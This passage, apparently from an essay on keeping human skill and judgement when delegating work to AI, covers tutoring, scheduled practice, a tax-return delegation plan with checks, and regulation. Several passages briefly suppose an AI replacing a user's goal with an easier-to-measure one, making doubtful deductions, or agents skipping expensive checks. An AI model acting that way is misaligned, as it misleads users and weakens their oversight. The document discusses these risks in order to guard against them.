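For learners, the best-tested safeguard is an AI tutor that gives hints instead of answers. Among Turkish pupils, an ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores, but a tutor of this kind did not. Working from hints is slower than asking for the solution, and pupils can usually switch to an ordinary chatbot. Hints are also of little use to an adult who only wants the job done.

Experienced workers can schedule practice without AI, as airline pilots and reactor operators already practice without other forms of automation. A translator might draft one contract a month alone and then compare it with the AI's version. This would show her what she still does well and what she has started to miss. The job would take longer, and she might have to explain the delay to her client. There is no good evidence yet on how often she would need to do this.

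Tomašev and colleagues suggest building such practice into the AI system. It would occasionally give people tasks it could do itself, to maintain their skills, even though this is less efficient. For junior staff, it would choose tasks slightly beyond their current ability and reduce its help as they improved. They also propose that experts explain their judgements or list the ways a result might fail, rather than just clicking to approve it.

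These ideas are untested, and they create problems. The system would need a record of what each employee can do, which an employer could use for other purposes. Clients might object to getting a trainee's work when the AI's was better. But a trial would be fairly simple. An agency could randomly choose half of its translators to do one contract in ten without AI help, then test all its translators unaided after six months.

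### Keeping hold of judgement

People who write down their goal and standards before consulting an AI system can judge the result against them. They are also more likely to notice if the system has replaced their goal with one that is easier to measure. A man looking for a care home for his father might write that it must be close enough for his sister to visit every day. If the AI recommends a better-rated home an hour away, he can see that it has put the rating ahead of daily visits. Writing this down takes a few minutes, though people who don't yet know what they want may find it difficult.

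Yao argues that schools and other institutions should also check judgement afterwards by assessing whether students can answer for work produced with AI, since a polished essay no longer shows that the student understands it. Cowell (2026), in *Knowing What You Handed Over*, suggests asking people to defend how they split a task and to mark where each part of the finished work came from. People who can do this also have a better idea of where to look when something turns out to be wrong.

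These are arguments rather than tested methods, and a finding Cowell mentions complicates them. In experiments on a classification task, people working with AI did better than the AI alone only when the AI decided how to divide the work. People divided it badly because they misjudged their own ability. This is a reason to be cautious about using confidence alone to choose which tasks to keep. But the finding doesn't imply that an AI should decide what a son wants for his father, because that question has no correct label to score his answer against.

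STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to come with a video in which an author explains the work, to show that they understand it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a researcher who submits something they can't explain risks their reputation.

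An author could still read out a script written by AI. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but they would take far more of the reviewers' time. The committee describes its rules as experimental, and it is too early to know whether they improve the papers. The rules have not kept the number of submissions down, even with a limit of five per author. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as recent editions received.

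### An example: delegating a tax return

Suppose a self-employed photographer has always prepared her own tax return and wants an AI agent to do most of it this year. She begins by writing down that she wants an accurate return, with a receipt to support every deduction. She would rather pay slightly more tax than make a doubtful claim. If she asked only for the lowest possible bill, the agent might make doubtful claims to reduce it.

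Next, she gives the agent last year's documents and compares its result with the return she already filed, which lets her spot differences quickly. Her old return may contain mistakes too, so she looks up the rule wherever the two disagree.

She then splits this year's return into parts.

| Part of the return | Who does it | How she checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting income records | The agent, from copies of her statements | She compares the total with her invoices and bank deposits |
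| Sorting expenses | The agent | The categories must add up to her total spending; she reads every large entry and a random sample of the small ones |
| Deciding what counts as a business expense | She does, before seeing the agent's proposal | She looks up the rule or asks an accountant where they disagree |
| Calculating the tax | The agent | She enters the same figures in separate tax software |
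| Submitting the return and paying | She does | She compares the final form with the figures she approved |

The agent gets neither her tax password nor her card. Its authority has clear limits, and she can withdraw that authority by removing the agent's access to the copies. Of the five conditions Mateescu proposes for legitimate delegation, these two are the easiest to put into practice.

Deciding about expenses before seeing the agent's proposals matters most for items such as a laptop that she also uses for films. If she estimates that 60% of its use is for work and the agent proposes 90%, she knows to look more closely. If she saw the 90% first, she might find a way to justify it.

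The sample of small expenses is a weaker check than it appears. If 5% of them are wrong, the chance that 20 random entries include at least one mistake is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

With 60 entries, the chance rises to about 95%. A clean sample of 20 is only modest reassurance, so she also reads all the large entries, where one mistake could cost more than many small ones. Reading entries won't reveal a deduction that the agent left out. To find missing deductions, she could give a model from another company a list of those common among photographers and ask which are missing, or pay an accountant to look over the return.

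Before submitting, she writes one line explaining each large figure and keeps it with the receipts. If she can't explain a figure, she asks the accountant. Next year, she could sort one month's expenses by hand before the agent does, to find out whether she still can.

This plan might take an afternoon, while handing everything to the agent might take ten minutes. Nobody has tested the plan as a whole, and it would be excessive for an employee with one payslip and no deductions. It also assumes that the filer knows roughly what a correct return looks like. Someone filing for the first time would do better to use the agent for the sorting and arithmetic and have an accountant settle the doubtful expenses.

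### Who has a reason to supply safeguards

AI companies have a clear reason to offer safeguards that users barely notice. Anthropic says that among its business customers, users of the automatic check submit about 25% more code changes, though early adopters may be more productive anyway. Companies have less reason to offer safeguards that slow people down, because users dislike them and can switch to a rival. They have even less reason to maintain their customers' skills, since a customer who can do the work alone can cancel more easily.

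The market therefore provides some protections but not others. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often let users choose between frequent permission requests and an automatic reviewer they may have little control over. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may skip expensive checks to compete on price or speed, and that thorough checking could become a luxury. They propose mandatory checks for some tasks, such as making financial transactions and handling health data.

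Employers and professional bodies often have stronger reasons to limit the risks of delegation, because they may have to pay for an error or be held responsible for it. But employers also gain from faster work, and may not care whether an employee who leaves next year can still do the work unaided.

Some regulators already require a confirmation step. Under European Union payment rules, banks must verify customers with two independent factors for most online payments and tie the approval to a specific amount and payee. An agent with a saved card therefore often can't complete a purchase alone. The rules exempt some payments, including some small ones, and a customer can approve a payment without reading the details.

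The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The Act specifically requires that these people be able to watch for automation bias. Organisations that use such systems must assign the oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as these.

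These duties mainly protect people from decisions that organisations make about them, such as rejecting a loan application. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include helping someone prepare their own tax return, and people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty under the Act to check its work.
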